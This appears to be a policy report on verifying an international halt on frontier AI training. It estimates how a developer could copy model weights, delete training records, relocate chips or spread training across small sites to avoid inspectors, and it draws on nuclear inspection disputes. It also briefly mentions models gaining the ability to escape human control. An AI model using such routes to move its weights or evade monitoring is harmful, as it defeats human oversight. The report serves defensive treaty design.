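The doubling time changed little under reanalysis. METR treats the human time for each task as exact, although some estimates rest on few attempts or on a guess. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, a post on the forum LessWrong, included that uncertainty in the calculation. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation, while the horizons themselves could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A 10% change in a four-month doubling time would put growth over twelve months between 6.6 and 10 times. ErnestScribbler did not test whether METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, which could make the doubling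 time itself wrong.

METR's time-horizon measurements are least reliable for long tasks, where they now matter most. The January 2026 version of its task set had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for only five of them. It later judged any horizon above 16 hours unreliable on that set. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's next update, came out in November and added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Progress on tasks that a computer can check continued to look exponential, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

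Growth in the time horizon is a poor guide to growth in danger, partly because equal multiples do not represent equal gains in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the data for 228 tasks and 26 models without METR's assumption that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of the time humans take. Difficulty barely rose between about 2 and 30 minutes, so a tenfold increase from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

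The tasks are also a selective sample. Epoch AI found that the recent acceleration on several measures was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where reinforcement learning works well because a computer can check the answer. Models' judgement lags behind their skill in these fields. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI ability and its staff found none of the designs useful, although the newest models had moved from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier to "borderline above the bar".

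Figures from inside the companies are lower still. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Naam calculates that agents succeed 80% of the time on real tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Extrapolating from METR's chart gives task lengths more than thirty times longer. The OpenAI figure includes Naam's own adjustment for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. Progress at OpenAI has still been quick by ordinary standards. According to the company's *Research acceleration* (2026), agents' success rate on research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October.

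None of these measures tracks the dangers a halt agreement is meant to prevent. A model may double its horizon on software tasks without becoming more able to help build a weapon or escape human control, and it may gain one of those abilities with hardly any change in its horizon. The table is useful for comparing one window with another, but a value of 1.4 does not mean 40% more danger.

### What one accused developer could gain

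An industry-wide trend also averages over many developers, each of which improves in jumps as training runs finish, so a growth factor of 1.4 over two months doesn't describe any particular company. A developer whose run ends on day 58 may gain a whole model generation during the window, while one with no run close to finishing may gain little beyond better methods.

The best public evidence on a single developer is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which came out of the eleven-week visit. On Anthropic's own index of test scores, its models had improved since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). At that rate, two months would bring nearly as much progress as four months did before. METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI in research, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no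 ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. If that is right, a developer could advance during the notice window by using its existing models to help develop the next one, even with its main training run paused.

There are reasons to discount this evidence somewhat. Anthropic redacted most of the material that METR found most informative, so outsiders have to trust METR's judgement. METR cautioned that the index covers easily checked tasks and that the earlier rate may have been unusually low. It gave a wider range of 1.3 to 3 times for the true speed-up. Naam cites work by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano suggesting that higher spending and other inputs explain much of the acceleration. Anthropic was also working normally, as a legal business, so its pace is not evidence of how much faster a company could go if it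 had 60 days to finish something forbidden.

An accused company might well train more slowly. Engineers could resign rather than take part in a treaty violation, and utilisation would drop with fewer people to repair faults. A fall from 40% to 32% would stretch the remaining 58 days of training to 72, past the end of the consultation. A company that rents chips abroad could lose them within hours if the cloud provider's government intervened. Losing 30% of the cluster would stretch the 58 days to 83. Chip suppliers have less leverage over so short a period, because installed chips keep working without new deliveries.

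These losses are conjecture, since no developer has yet been accused under a halt agreement, and they would vary by developer. Notice alone might wreck the schedule of a private company with foreign staff, rented chips and customers to keep. A state laboratory with its own chips and power supply, whose staff cannot easily resign, would be much harder to slow down. For that laboratory, the 58 days in the worked case could be close to right, or too long if the government gives it other companies' chips.

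## Moving chips, model weights and records before inspectors arrive

A developer that cannot finish its training run before the consultation ends can still use the time to put the run beyond inspectors' reach. It might copy the model weights to another site, remove the records of what it trained, or take away the chips. Copying the weights can take minutes, while moving a large cluster takes far longer and stops it from training during the move.

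### Copying the weights

The time needed is the size of the file divided by the speed of the connection:

seconds to copy = parameters × bytes per parameter × 8 ÷ bits per second

A model's weights are made up of individual numbers called parameters. The largest version of Llama 3.1, a model Meta released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters, which fill 810 gigabytes at two bytes each. To resume training, a developer needs a fuller checkpoint, which also holds the training software's running averages of recent adjustments and is typically about seven times as large as the weights alone.

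| What the developer copies | Size | At 100 megabits a second | At 10 gigabits a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights of a 405-billion-parameter model | 0.8 terabytes | 18 hours | 11 minutes |
| Full checkpoint of the same model | 5.7 terabytes | 5 days | 76 minutes |
| Weights of a model ten times larger | 8.1 terabytes | 7.5 days | 1.8 hours |

Some households have the slower connection, and the faster one is an assumed speed for a data centre's outside line. According to Rahman's *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026), links between machines inside a modern data centre run at 400 gigabits a second or more.

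Even the IAEA's two-hour notice would be long enough to make every copy in the last column, so cutting consultation from 60 days to ten would not prevent any of them. Engineers also keep backup checkpoints in case equipment fails, so a copy may already be elsewhere when the notice arrives.

Any control on copying has to be in place before the dispute. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 University of Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, describes a "digital perimeter" that monitors every connection out of a data centre. In one version, equipment at the boundary encrypts all outgoing data with two keys, one from each state, so neither can read a copy without the other's consent. Inspectors would first have to confirm that nothing else in the building could transmit data. Harack and colleagues still consider the perimeter imperfect, because a monitor can detect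 data leaving without identifying what it contains.

Sixteen H100s have enough memory to run the copy of the 405-billion-parameter model. Finishing State B's training run would take far more computing power, since the remaining 40% amounts to 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The copy preserves the developer's progress so far, but the developer would need another large cluster to go further.

### Records of past training

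An inspector who arrives on day 60 can see what the chips are doing then, but needs records to find out what they did in the previous months. Harack and colleagues divide these records into a training plan, which lists the data, algorithms and settings, and a transcript, which covers what happened during the run and includes saved versions of the weights. The inspector can then repeat selected stretches of training and compare the results with the saved weights to test whether the declared run produced the declared model. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, would add interviews with staff and reviews of documents and code.

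Inspectors may also need to show that no other run took place. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) proposes compute accounting, in which a data centre keeps a register of what its chips have done. Inspectors check the entries, partly by rerunning some of the work, and then assess whether the unexplained chip-hours would be enough for a forbidden run.

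How hard it is to leave a run out of the records depends on the treaty's compute limit. In 60 days, State B's 100,000 chips supply 144 million chip-hours. Finishing the run would take about 139 million, too many to plausibly go missing from a register. But a run at MIRI's proposed limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would need only about 700,000, or less than 0.5% of the total. A limit this low gives State A more warning but requires the developer to account for more than 99.5% of its chips' time.

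A developer can delete a register faster than it can copy a model. To deal with this, the Oxford report proposes cryptographic commitments, which are short strings of characters that a computer calculates from files. The developer sends the strings to State A as the work proceeds. They do not reveal what the files contain, but if anyone later alters a file, it will no longer match its string. The developer could still destroy the file, but State A would know that it had existed and when.

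Electricity suppliers also hold some evidence. A 100-megawatt cluster uses about 144 gigawatt-hours in 60 days, and Wasil and colleagues suggest converting energy use into a rough estimate of computation. They expect such estimates to reveal only large violations. Total energy use also wouldn't show how much of the computation was training and how much was inference.

Harack and colleagues conclude that states could not verify rules about data-centre computation today, but could after about five years of serious effort. They deliberately assume difficult conditions, in which developers can train across many sites with little loss, algorithms improve quickly, and the treaty covers even secret military work. Some monitoring hardware, attached to network equipment instead of built into chips, might take only months to design and install. The scheme also needs a neutral data centre where two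 states can check each other's secret files without reading them, and nobody has publicly solved the security problems of building one. Verifying what equipment a building contains is much easier, because arms inspectors have done similar work for decades. If a halt began tomorrow, inspectors could count a developer's chips with some confidence but could not reliably determine what those chips had computed.

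### Taking away the chips

A recent Nvidia rack, the GB200 NVL72, is equivalent to about 160 H100s. It weighs roughly 1.4 tonnes, draws about 120 kilowatts and needs liquid cooling. Matching State B's cluster would take about 610 of these racks, with a total weight of about 850 tonnes. With enough lorries and technicians, a government could probably empty the building well within 60 days, as Iraq and Iran did at some nuclear sites.

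Putting the chips back to work takes longer. They need a building with enough power and cooling, and engineers have to reconnect and test thousands of machines. xAI has said that its first large cluster, with 100,000 H100s, began training 19 days after the first rack arrived, in a building it had spent months preparing. That was an unusually fast project. Even at that speed, a move would stretch State B's remaining 58 days to at least 77, well past the end of the consultation. A developer that moves its main cluster therefore gives up its chance of finishing within the window, though it may accept this if it expects to lose the site anyway and wants the chips for a later attempt.

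Once the chips are running again, outsiders may detect their power use and heat. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) estimates how well outsiders could find sites of different sizes. The last column below comes from applying the earlier training formula to State B's remaining work.

| H100s at the site | Power | What outsiders could detect | Time to finish the run |
|---|---|---|---|
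| 100,000 | About 100 MW | Difficult to hide, though not impossible | 58 days |
| 10,000 | About 10 MW | Usually detectable from its large cooling plant | 19 months |
| 1,000 | About 1 MW | Cooling similar to a hospital's or hotel's | 16 years |
| 100 | About 0.1 MW | No distinctive outward sign | 160 years |

The hardest sites to find are far too small to finish the run in time. State B's fastest option is to resume the run from a copied checkpoint on a second large cluster that is already working. Success depends mainly on whether State A knew about that cluster before the dispute.

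The evidence for the 10-megawatt boundary is thin. It rests largely on one program for classifying satellite images, which found every test site above that size and missed all four below it. Intelligence agencies may do better, but Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out a deliberately hidden site with between 10,000 and 100,000 H100s. They also don't estimate how long a search would take, and finding a site after three months would not help a government that has only 60 days.

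### Spreading the work over many sites

A developer could also distribute the training among many small sites. Each site trains its own copy of the model for a number of steps. The sites then exchange compressed summaries of their changes, average them and continue. Exchanging data less often makes slow connections usable, but the copies diverge between exchanges, which wastes some computation.

Rahman, a researcher at MIRI, built a simulator to test whether training across many small sites could defeat the halt in Scher and colleagues' proposed treaty, which requires registration of any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s. He assumed that every site stayed below that size, had a 100-megabit connection and could train for up to about two years. In the simulation, two sites with $1.6 million of hardware could pass the treaty's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP. Reaching 10²⁵ took 34 sites and $31 million,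 about three times the cost of training in one place. Reaching 10²⁶ took 4,706 sites and $3.8 billion.

In the cases Rahman modelled, computation spread across small sites was 15% to 80% as efficient as computation in a single cluster. The small sites also have too little memory for a large model, so the developer has to train a smaller one for longer than is efficient. He estimates that a model of efficient size trained in one place could match the 10²⁶ result with about a fifth of the compute. He thinks this overstates the loss in milder cases, because developers often deliberately choose smaller models that are cheaper to run.

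State B's remaining work is twice the largest amount in Rahman's results, so a network of tiny sites could not finish it in 60 days. Such a network would be more dangerous as a secret programme started long before any accusation. Larger sites with fast connections would lose much less. Rahman cites an earlier study that found it feasible to join 23 large data centres with 4,800 kilometres of fibre. A developer that already had several big sites could therefore lose one and continue at the others.

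These results depend on extrapolation. The largest published run using the method produced a model with about 72 billion parameters and used less than 10²⁴ FLOP. Rahman took his main efficiency figures from experiments with at most 16 copies of a model and extended them to up to 250 times as many copies. He considers the broad finding robust but the figures above 10²⁶ FLOP very uncertain.

Spreading out also takes more people. Somebody has to buy, install and repair the equipment at every site, and each of those workers could report it. Rahman expects the risk of exposure to build up over time, which makes informants a bigger threat to a two-year programme than to a 60-day dash. He rated several ways of detecting or preventing such a network:

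| Measure | Against a company or other private group | Against a state |
|---|---|---|
| Chip registry with location checks | High | Medium |
| Whistleblower programmes | High | Low |
| Short-notice inspections | Medium | Medium |
| Registration of clusters with large memory | Medium | Medium |
| Monitoring of internet traffic | Very low | Very low |

The low rating for whistleblowers matters if State B's government ordered the run, because State A can do little to protect an informant there. Registering clusters by memory would make small sites less useful, and Rahman estimates that it would raise the cost of a secret 10²⁵ run by about half. MIRI's earlier summary of the research, *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026), was more optimistic, saying that the rule would nearly double the cost of secret frontier training and that the combined measures made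 lasting secrecy highly unlikely. The full paper acknowledges that no single measure would defeat a determined state. Both versions assume that the treaty's members have located most of the world's AI chips at the start.

### Counting the chips before a dispute

Inspectors who find an empty room can prove very little if nobody counted the chips earlier. The developer can say that it never had the chips, or sold them last year, and State A has to find them to show otherwise. An inventory taken when the treaty begins shifts that burden to the developer, which has to explain the difference if inspectors recorded 100,000 chips in a building and later find 60,000. The treaty can make an unexplained absence a breach in itself, so that State A need not prove what the missing chips were used for.

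Scher and Thiergart think inspectors could use existing methods to check that chips stay in data centres. They would visit, count the chips and install cameras to show that none leave. Each chip needs an identity that is hard to fake. The Oxford report describes a low-tech option, which is to glue a patch of glitter to the chip and photograph the pattern, which is almost impossible to copy. Chips that report their own location would make counting easier, but Rahman notes that current hardware lacks this feature.

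Inspectors could check the inventory later, and quickly, by sampling it. If a tenth of the chips were missing, checking 30 recorded positions at random would reveal at least one gap about 96% of the time. To detect a 1% loss with similar confidence, inspectors would have to check about 300 positions. By contrast, Harack and colleagues expect that a full inspection of one large data centre would be a substantial task and that frequent full inspections everywhere would be infeasible.

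The inventory also needs to allow for breakdowns. Rahman cites Meta's training of Llama 3.1, where hardware failed about once in every 50,000 chip-hours. At that rate, State B's cluster would have nearly 2,900 failures in 60 days. Many would not require a new chip, but a developer could truthfully say that hundreds had left for repair. Inspectors could count every broken chip before it leaves or require the developer to keep it on site.

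Checking whether the first count was complete is harder. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI data that link 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. They think further work could identify the owners of many of the rest, leaving perhaps a million unaccounted for. If each of those matched an H100, they would equal ten clusters the size of State B's. An inventory would have to cover about 99.5% of the world's chips to leave no more than one such cluster uncounted, though the uncounted chips would probably be scattered among many owners.

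New chips are easier to follow because one company, TSMC in Taiwan, makes almost all of the advanced processors, and only three companies make the high-speed memory they need. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that if the treaty's members tracked every chip from the factory, they would need to search for hidden stocks only when the treaty began. Governments could start tracking before they agreed on a halt, and the number of chips unaccounted for would shrink as older ones wore out.

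## How accused parties used the time in earlier disputes

No government has yet accused a developer of breaking an AI halt, so the closest evidence on what accused parties do while they wait comes from nuclear inspections. Iraq, North Korea and Iran have all delayed inspectors, for between three days and almost four years. They sometimes used the time to move equipment, alter a building or continue production. In a few other disputes, the delay gave a government time to back down or allowed the accusation to be shown wrong.

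### Equipment on lorries

The ceasefire terms after the 1991 Gulf War required Iraq to declare everything it had related to nuclear weapons. Iraq replied on 18 April that it had nothing to declare, then listed some materials and facilities nine days later. Inspectors from the IAEA and a new UN Special Commission began checking the list in May.

On 23 June 1991, a UN inspection team arrived at an army barracks at Abu Ghraib, near Baghdad. Iraqi officials turned the inspectors away that day and again on 25 June. When they let the team in on 26 June, the equipment it had come to see was gone, according to a photograph caption in the United Nations' *UN Team Carries out Inspections Aimed at Eliminating Iraq's Chemical, Biological*. The UN Security Council discussed the incident that evening, and its *Provisional Verbatim Record of the Two Thousand Nine Hundred and Ninety-Fifth Meeting* (1991)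 quotes the American representative describing work crews "frantically removing the equipment" while officials kept the inspectors out. At one point the team had to stand aside to let heavy moving equipment into the site. The French representative said four days had been lost.

On 28 June, Iraq refused the team entry to a second military site, at Falluja. *U.N. to Send Special Mission to Baghdad* (1991) reports that the inspectors saw and photographed trucks there loaded with the material they wanted to examine. The chief inspector had ordered Iraq to move nothing from either site until the inspections were over, according to the IAEA's *Iraq's Non-Compliance with Its Safeguards Obligations* (1991), but Iraq ignored the order at both sites.

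Iraq gained little from the delay. On 7 July, two weeks after the first refusal, it admitted to a large secret programme for enriching uranium, mainly with electromagnets. Inspectors then recovered parts that the Iraqi military had scattered and partly destroyed. This is the best-proven case of an accused state using a delay to hide something, because the evidence includes photographs, an admission and the hardware.

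However, the delay explains only part of the concealment. The American representative said Iraq had started dismantling its nuclear sites before the first inspection and was using Abu Ghraib as a temporary store. The three days let Iraq move the equipment a second time, but also helped to expose the programme, because the machinery was heavy and the lorries were easy to photograph. Copying model weights would involve no comparable activity that State A's satellites could detect.

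In March 1996 Iraq kept inspectors out of a site suspected of holding military papers and admitted them a day later. According to the Washington Institute, the inspectors found that all the important documents were gone. This is weaker evidence of removal than the photographs from Falluja, because the inspectors had to infer what had been there.

### Altering the evidence

In 1994, North Korea destroyed evidence of its earlier nuclear activity in about six weeks. Inspectors suspected that it had separated more plutonium than it had declared, and they hoped to check by measuring the fuel in its small reactor at Yongbyon. North Korea said this fuel was the reactor's first load. Measurements of selected rods could confirm this or show that an earlier load had been removed, but only if inspectors knew where in the reactor each rod had been.

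IAEA's *Implementation of the Agreement between the Agency and the Democratic People's Republic* (1994) gives the dates of the dispute over North Korea's reactor fuel. In February 1993 the agency explained which rods it would need to select and secure. On 19 April 1994 North Korea gave notice that it would refuel the reactor "at an early date", and on 12 May it told the agency it had already begun. The two sides held talks from 25 to 27 May but did not agree. The IAEA warned that, at the current pace, it would be impossible within days to set rods aside. On 30 May the UN Security Council urged North Korea to preserve the evidence, and the agency offered three ways to continue refuelling that would have preserved it. By early June it was too late to set the rods aside, and the IAEA called the loss irreversible.

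North Korea undoubtedly unloaded the fuel, and afterwards it was much harder to establish whether it had hidden plutonium from an earlier load. That may have been the purpose. The delay did not give it new plutonium at that stage, since inspectors stayed at the site and were reasonably confident that nobody had diverted the discharged fuel. The nearest equivalent in an AI halt would be a developer that destroys the records of its past training while governments argue over how to inspect them.

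Iran altered several sites before inspectors could sample them. In February 2003 the IAEA asked to visit the Kalaye Electric Company, a workshop in Tehran, and swab it for traces of uranium. Iran allowed partial access in March but no sampling until August. By then it had extensively renovated the workshop. The swabs still picked up particles of enriched uranium, and in October Iran acknowledged that it had tested centrifuges there.

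The delay at Parchin, an Iranian military complex, was far longer. In January 2012 the IAEA asked to see a building where it suspected past tests of explosives for a nuclear weapon. Within weeks, satellite images showed water running from the building, and later demolition, earth-moving and fresh asphalt. Inspectors got access only in September 2015, 44 months after the request. Iranian staff took samples under IAEA monitoring. The agency found two particles of processed natural uranium in them, too few to prove that Iran had used nuclear material there. It rejected Iran's explanation that the building had stored chemicals, and concluded that the work at the site had seriously damaged its ability to check what had happened there.

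Two other Iranian cases show that the value of a quick inspection depends on how much was removed before the accusation. Iran razed a research site at Lavizan-Shian, in Tehran, between August 2003 and March 2004. Inspectors first visited in June 2004, so most or all of the demolition came before they asked for access. Iran said it had cleared the land to return it to the city. In September 2018 Israel's prime minister publicly identified a warehouse at Turquzabad, near Tehran, and claimed that Iran had already been removing material from it. The IAEA sampled the site in February 2019 and found particles of processed uranium. Inspecting sooner after the accusation might have preserved more at Turquzabad, but it could not have saved the buildings at Lavizan-Shian.

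### The argument over 24 days

These precedents shaped the 2015 dispute over the Iran nuclear deal, which gave Iran up to 24 days to admit inspectors to an undeclared site. Ernest Moniz, the US energy secretary and a nuclear physicist, defended the limit. Uranium takes hundreds of millions of years to decay, and tiny particles lodge in cracks and ventilation ducts, where a thorough cleaning can miss them. Iran had about six months to clean Kalaye Electric and still failed to remove all the particles. A large enrichment plant would be even harder to clear in 24 days, particularly under American satellite surveillance.

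Supporters also argued that the 24-day limit improved on the existing rules, under which a state could refuse entry and prolong the argument, as Iran did over Parchin. The deal at least set a date by which refusal became a violation.

Olli Heinonen, a former head of inspections at the IAEA, and David Albright, who runs a research institute on nuclear proliferation, considered smaller sites, where a government could quickly remove a modest number of centrifuges, then replace the floor, repaint and take out the ventilation system. Some weapons work, such as computer modelling and certain tests with conventional explosives, uses no uranium and might leave nothing for a swab to detect. The same is true of making centrifuge parts.

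Both arguments were sound for the sites each side had in mind. Moniz's argument depends on physical residue that is hard to destroy, while the critics cited activities that leave no such residue. AI training resembles the critics' examples because its main traces are files, which a developer could delete well within 24 days. No request for access under the deal ran through the whole timetable, so the 24-day limit was never fully tested.

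### Production that continued

In late 2002, North Korea went beyond hiding its past nuclear work and restarted its plutonium programme. It had frozen its plutonium facilities under a 1994 agreement, and the spent fuel from the disputed unloading was stored in a pond under IAEA seals. In October 2002, the United States announced that North Korea had admitted to a second, secret programme using uranium. The United States and its partners then suspended the oil deliveries they had promised in return for the freeze.

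According to the IAEA's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards*, North Korea announced on 12 December 2002 that it would end its nuclear freeze the next day. The IAEA asked for urgent technical talks and for North Korea to leave the seals and cameras alone. North Korea started cutting the seals on 22 December and ordered the inspectors out on 27 December. It declared its withdrawal from the NPT effective on 11 January 2003. The IAEA's board referred the matter to the UN Security Council on 12 February, and the Council expressed "concern" on 9 April, 118 days after North Korea's first announcement.

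It is harder to prove what North Korea did in those months, because no inspectors were there. In late February the IAEA saw signs in satellite images that the reactor was running again, but said it could not verify this (UN News, *IAEA deplores alleged restart of nuclear facility in DPR of Korea*, 2003). In April, North Korean officials claimed to have reprocessed all 8,000 spent fuel rods, enough for five or six weapons. Few people believed them, according to the Congressional Research Service (2004).

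Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, visited in January 2004. His hosts showed him an empty pond and what they said was plutonium, and told him they had reprocessed the rods between January and June 2003. Those dates do not fit the claim made in April. The Arms Control Association reported that Hecker told a Senate committee the plutonium, if genuine, could have come from an earlier batch. North Korea's nuclear test in October 2006 made the reprocessing claim more believable but did not settle the dates. The evidence suggests that North Korea removed the fuel and separated a good deal of plutonium within about a year, but it does not support an exact timetable.

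The other governments held back during those months because they disagreed and because an attack on North Korea risked a war. No treaty required them to wait, so the case is better evidence of how long governments take to act than of the effect of a treaty's notice period.

Better measurements are available for Iran in 2025. Iranian and American negotiators began talks on 12 April, and Israel attacked on 13 June, 62 days later. Iran went on enriching uranium to 60% throughout, a level close to weapon grade. The IAEA's quarterly reports make it possible to compare its pace before and during the talks:

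| Period | Growth in the stock of 60% uranium | Average per day |
|---|---|---|
| 26 October 2024 to 8 February 2025 | 182 to 275 kg | 0.9 kg |
| 8 February to 17 May 2025 | 275 to 409 kg | 1.4 kg |
| 17 May to 13 June 2025 (the last figure is an estimate) | 409 to 441 kg | 1.2 kg |

Iran added about 80 kg of enriched uranium to its stock during the talks, but the talks did not cause the enrichment. Iran had already increased production in December 2024, four months before the talks began, and the averages show no further acceleration.

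### Moved to hide or moved to protect

The location of Iran's uranium at the time of the bombing became a separate dispute. On 19 June the White House said that President Trump would decide within two weeks whether to strike. Satellite images from that day and the next showed lorries and earth-moving machines at the entrance to the Fordow enrichment plant. The United States joined the attack on 22 June, hitting Fordow, the enrichment plant at Natanz and the nuclear complex at Isfahan.

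Iran could have been taking uranium away, or blocking the tunnels with soil to protect what was inside. On the day of Israel's first attack, Iran's foreign minister had announced special measures to protect nuclear material. The whole stock of uranium enriched to 60% would fit in a few dozen containers the size of diving cylinders, so a small convoy could have carried it. American officials said they had seen no intelligence that Iran had moved it. Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, initially said Iran might have moved some, and later that he believed most of it was still at the damaged sites. In November 2025 the agency reported that it had been unable to verify the stock for five months.

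Even proof of a move would not have shown why it was made. During the bombing in 1991, Iraq took highly enriched uranium from its main research centre and buried it in pits on farmland. The IAEA Bulletin (1992) reports that the Iraqis readily showed inspectors where it was and helped verify it. At about the same time, Iraq was hiding its enrichment equipment. If State B's developer moves a checkpoint to another site after notice, it could likewise say it was guarding against an attack. State A would learn more from whether the developer declared the new location than from the move itself.

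Later that summer, Iran had a fixed 30 days, from 28 August to 27 September, before UN sanctions returned. France, Germany and the United Kingdom offered to postpone the sanctions for up to six months if Iran let inspectors back in, accounted for its enriched uranium and resumed talks with Washington. On 9 September Iran and the IAEA agreed in Cairo on procedures for resuming inspections. Inspectors did some work at sites that had not been hit in the attacks, but Iran did not account for its uranium enriched to 60%, and the three governments judged its concessions insufficient. The Security Council voted against continuing sanctions relief on 19 September, and a week later it rejected a six-month delay.

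The IAEA saw no sign that Iran was enriching uranium during that month. Analysts found construction continuing at a deep underground site near Natanz, but Iran had started digging there years earlier. Iran seems to have spent most of the period bargaining. The deadline led it to make a written concession within two weeks, the Cairo agreement, on the condition that the sanctions not return. After they returned, Iran said the agreement no longer applied.

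### Time that served the accuser

North Korea had first tried to leave the NPT in 1993. It gave notice on 12 March, and American diplomats used the three-month notice period to negotiate. On 11 June, one day before the withdrawal would have taken effect, they persuaded North Korea to suspend it and accept normal inspections of seven declared sites, according to a United Nations account. The notice period gave the negotiators a deadline while North Korea was still legally a party to the treaty.

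The result was only a partial success. North Korea continued to obstruct inspectors and unloaded the reactor the following spring. In January 2003 it exploited the suspension, arguing that it had served all but one day of its three months' notice and could leave the next day. A halt agreement could prevent this by stating that a suspended notice lapses and that any new notice must run for the full period.

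Kumchang-ri is the clearest case of a delay that corrected a mistake. In August 1998 *The New York Times* reported that American intelligence agencies suspected North Korea of building a secret reactor or reprocessing plant under a mountain there. North Korea at first asked for $300 million in exchange for access. The two governments reached an agreement in March 1999 that also involved American food aid, and a US team toured the site in May, nine months after the report. The team found a large network of empty, unfinished tunnels. The State Department concluded that the site contained no reactor or reprocessing plant, and that the tunnels as built were unsuitable for the type of reactor North Korea used. A second visit a year later found no significant change.

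North Korea could have removed equipment during those nine months, but it could hardly have disguised the dimensions of the tunnels, so the visit was convincing despite the delay. The layout of a data centre would give inspectors less conclusive evidence.

Iraq's accusers, led by the United States, invaded in 2003 before UN inspectors had finished their work. The inspectors had returned on 27 November 2002 and left 111 days later, on 18 March 2003, because the invasion was about to begin. On 7 March the chief weapons inspector, Hans Blix, had told the UN Security Council that he needed months, rather than weeks or years, to finish the main disarmament tasks. The IAEA told the same meeting that it had found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme. After the invasion, the American-led Iraq Survey Group searched for more than a year. It found some old chemical shells but no stockpiles, and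 judged that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991.

A few more months of inspections could have prevented the war only if Washington had accepted the inspectors' findings, and it had already discounted the ones it received in March. Iraq's conduct in 1991 also made its truthful denials in 2003 harder to believe. The case shows how much damage an error can do when a state acts on its own judgement while checks that might correct it are still under way.

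### A surge before a ban

Conservation offers a larger sample. CITES, the treaty on trade in endangered species, can move a species from a list that restricts commercial trade to one that bans it. The ban usually takes effect 240 to 420 days after a government proposes it, so traders have warning. In a 2007 *Nature* commentary, *Wildlife trade bans can increase trading*, Philippe Rivalan and colleagues examined recorded legal imports during that interval and reported "a spike in trade volumes" associated with the change.

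The increase could be severe for a small population. The Wire Science's *Are Wildlife Trade Bans Doing the Opposite of What They Intend?* reports that dealers sold about 2,800 Kleinmann's tortoises in 1994, the year before a ban on the trade. That was equal to half the estimated number of adults in the wild. This is one case, so it can't be used to estimate the average surge.

The spike is hard to interpret because governments may propose a ban in response to growing trade, in which case some of the increase would have happened anyway. Heid and Márquez-Ramos (2020), in *Wildlife Trade Policy and the Decline of Wildlife*, explain that the species governments choose to protect are not a random sample, and that the treaty's trade data, which come from permits, contain considerable errors. Susan Mainka of the World Conservation Union objected that a long series of proposals on elephants since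 1989 had not produced similar surges (ENN, *Ban on Selling Wildlife May Fuel Trade*), but she was speaking of illegal trade, while Rivalan had measured legal trade.

A ban can still work even if there is a surge before it takes effect. Heid and Márquez-Ramos followed 7,379 animal populations and found that they were about 20% larger 11 to 15 years after their species came under the treaty, mainly because of countries with strong enforcement. A tortoise population can recover in that time if enough animals remain, but later enforcement cannot undo a finished training run.

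The traders were also acting lawfully, and there were many of them. They were more like AI companies between the announcement of a halt and its start, when everyone may still train, than like a single developer accused of breaking a halt. The wildlife evidence suggests that companies might use the time before a halt to bring training runs forward.

### How much the delay explains

In each nuclear case the accused acted during the delay, but some of what it did would have happened anyway. The effect of the delay is the difference between what the accused did and what it would have done if inspectors or sanctions had arrived at once. Nobody can directly observe what it would have done, though earlier plans and changes of pace give some indication.

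| Case | Length of delay | What the accused did | Likely effect of the delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq, Abu Ghraib, 1991 | 3 days | Removed enrichment equipment | Large for this move, but the hiding had begun earlier |
| North Korea, 1994 | About 6 weeks | Unloaded fuel and destroyed evidence | Refuelling was already planned; the loss of evidence was avoidable |
| North Korea, 2002–03 | About 6 months | Expelled inspectors and probably reprocessed fuel | Uncertain; only forceful action might have stopped it |
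| Iran, Kalaye Electric, 2003 | About 6 months | Renovated the workshop | Probably large |
| Iran, Parchin, 2012–15 | 44 months | Demolished structures and moved earth | Probably large; the work began within weeks of the request |
| Iran, talks in 2025 | 62 days | Added about 80 kg of 60% uranium | No visible change of pace, but more time to produce |

For a training run, the last row of the table matters as much as the first, because a developer can benefit from the delay without reacting to the notice. Evidence that the developer did not speed up would therefore do little to reassure State A.

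A drafter cannot estimate from these cases how often accused parties misuse time. Delay hurt the accuser in five of the seven main cases (the first five in the table) and helped in two (North Korea in 1993 and Kumchang-ri). That count excludes the 2025 disputes, where the effects are mixed or unknown, and Iraq in 2003, where the accusers cut the wait short. Even if the seven were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for the true share of harmful delays would run from about 29% to 96%. They are not random, and they involve only three governments, each of which learned from its earlier disputes.

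The selection of cases could bias the result in either direction. Historians write about crises, so consultations that quietly cleared up a misunderstanding are easy to miss. Cases where a government successfully used a delay to hide something would also be missing. All three accused states were much weaker than the United States, and the government of a Chinese or American developer would have less reason to fear its accuser.

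The cases are better evidence of how fast an accused party can act than of how likely it is to try. Iraq cleared heavy equipment from a barracks in three days, a few months after losing a war, and North Korea destroyed the evidence in its reactor within about three weeks of telling the IAEA that unloading had begun. A consultation period of weeks therefore gives a determined government enough time to move equipment or destroy evidence.

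## Nuclear breakout time and how warning periods were sized against it

Before any dispute begins, nuclear planners have also tried to secure enough time for a response. They estimated how long a state would need to make a bomb, then tried to limit its material and equipment to keep that time long enough.

### A year's warning

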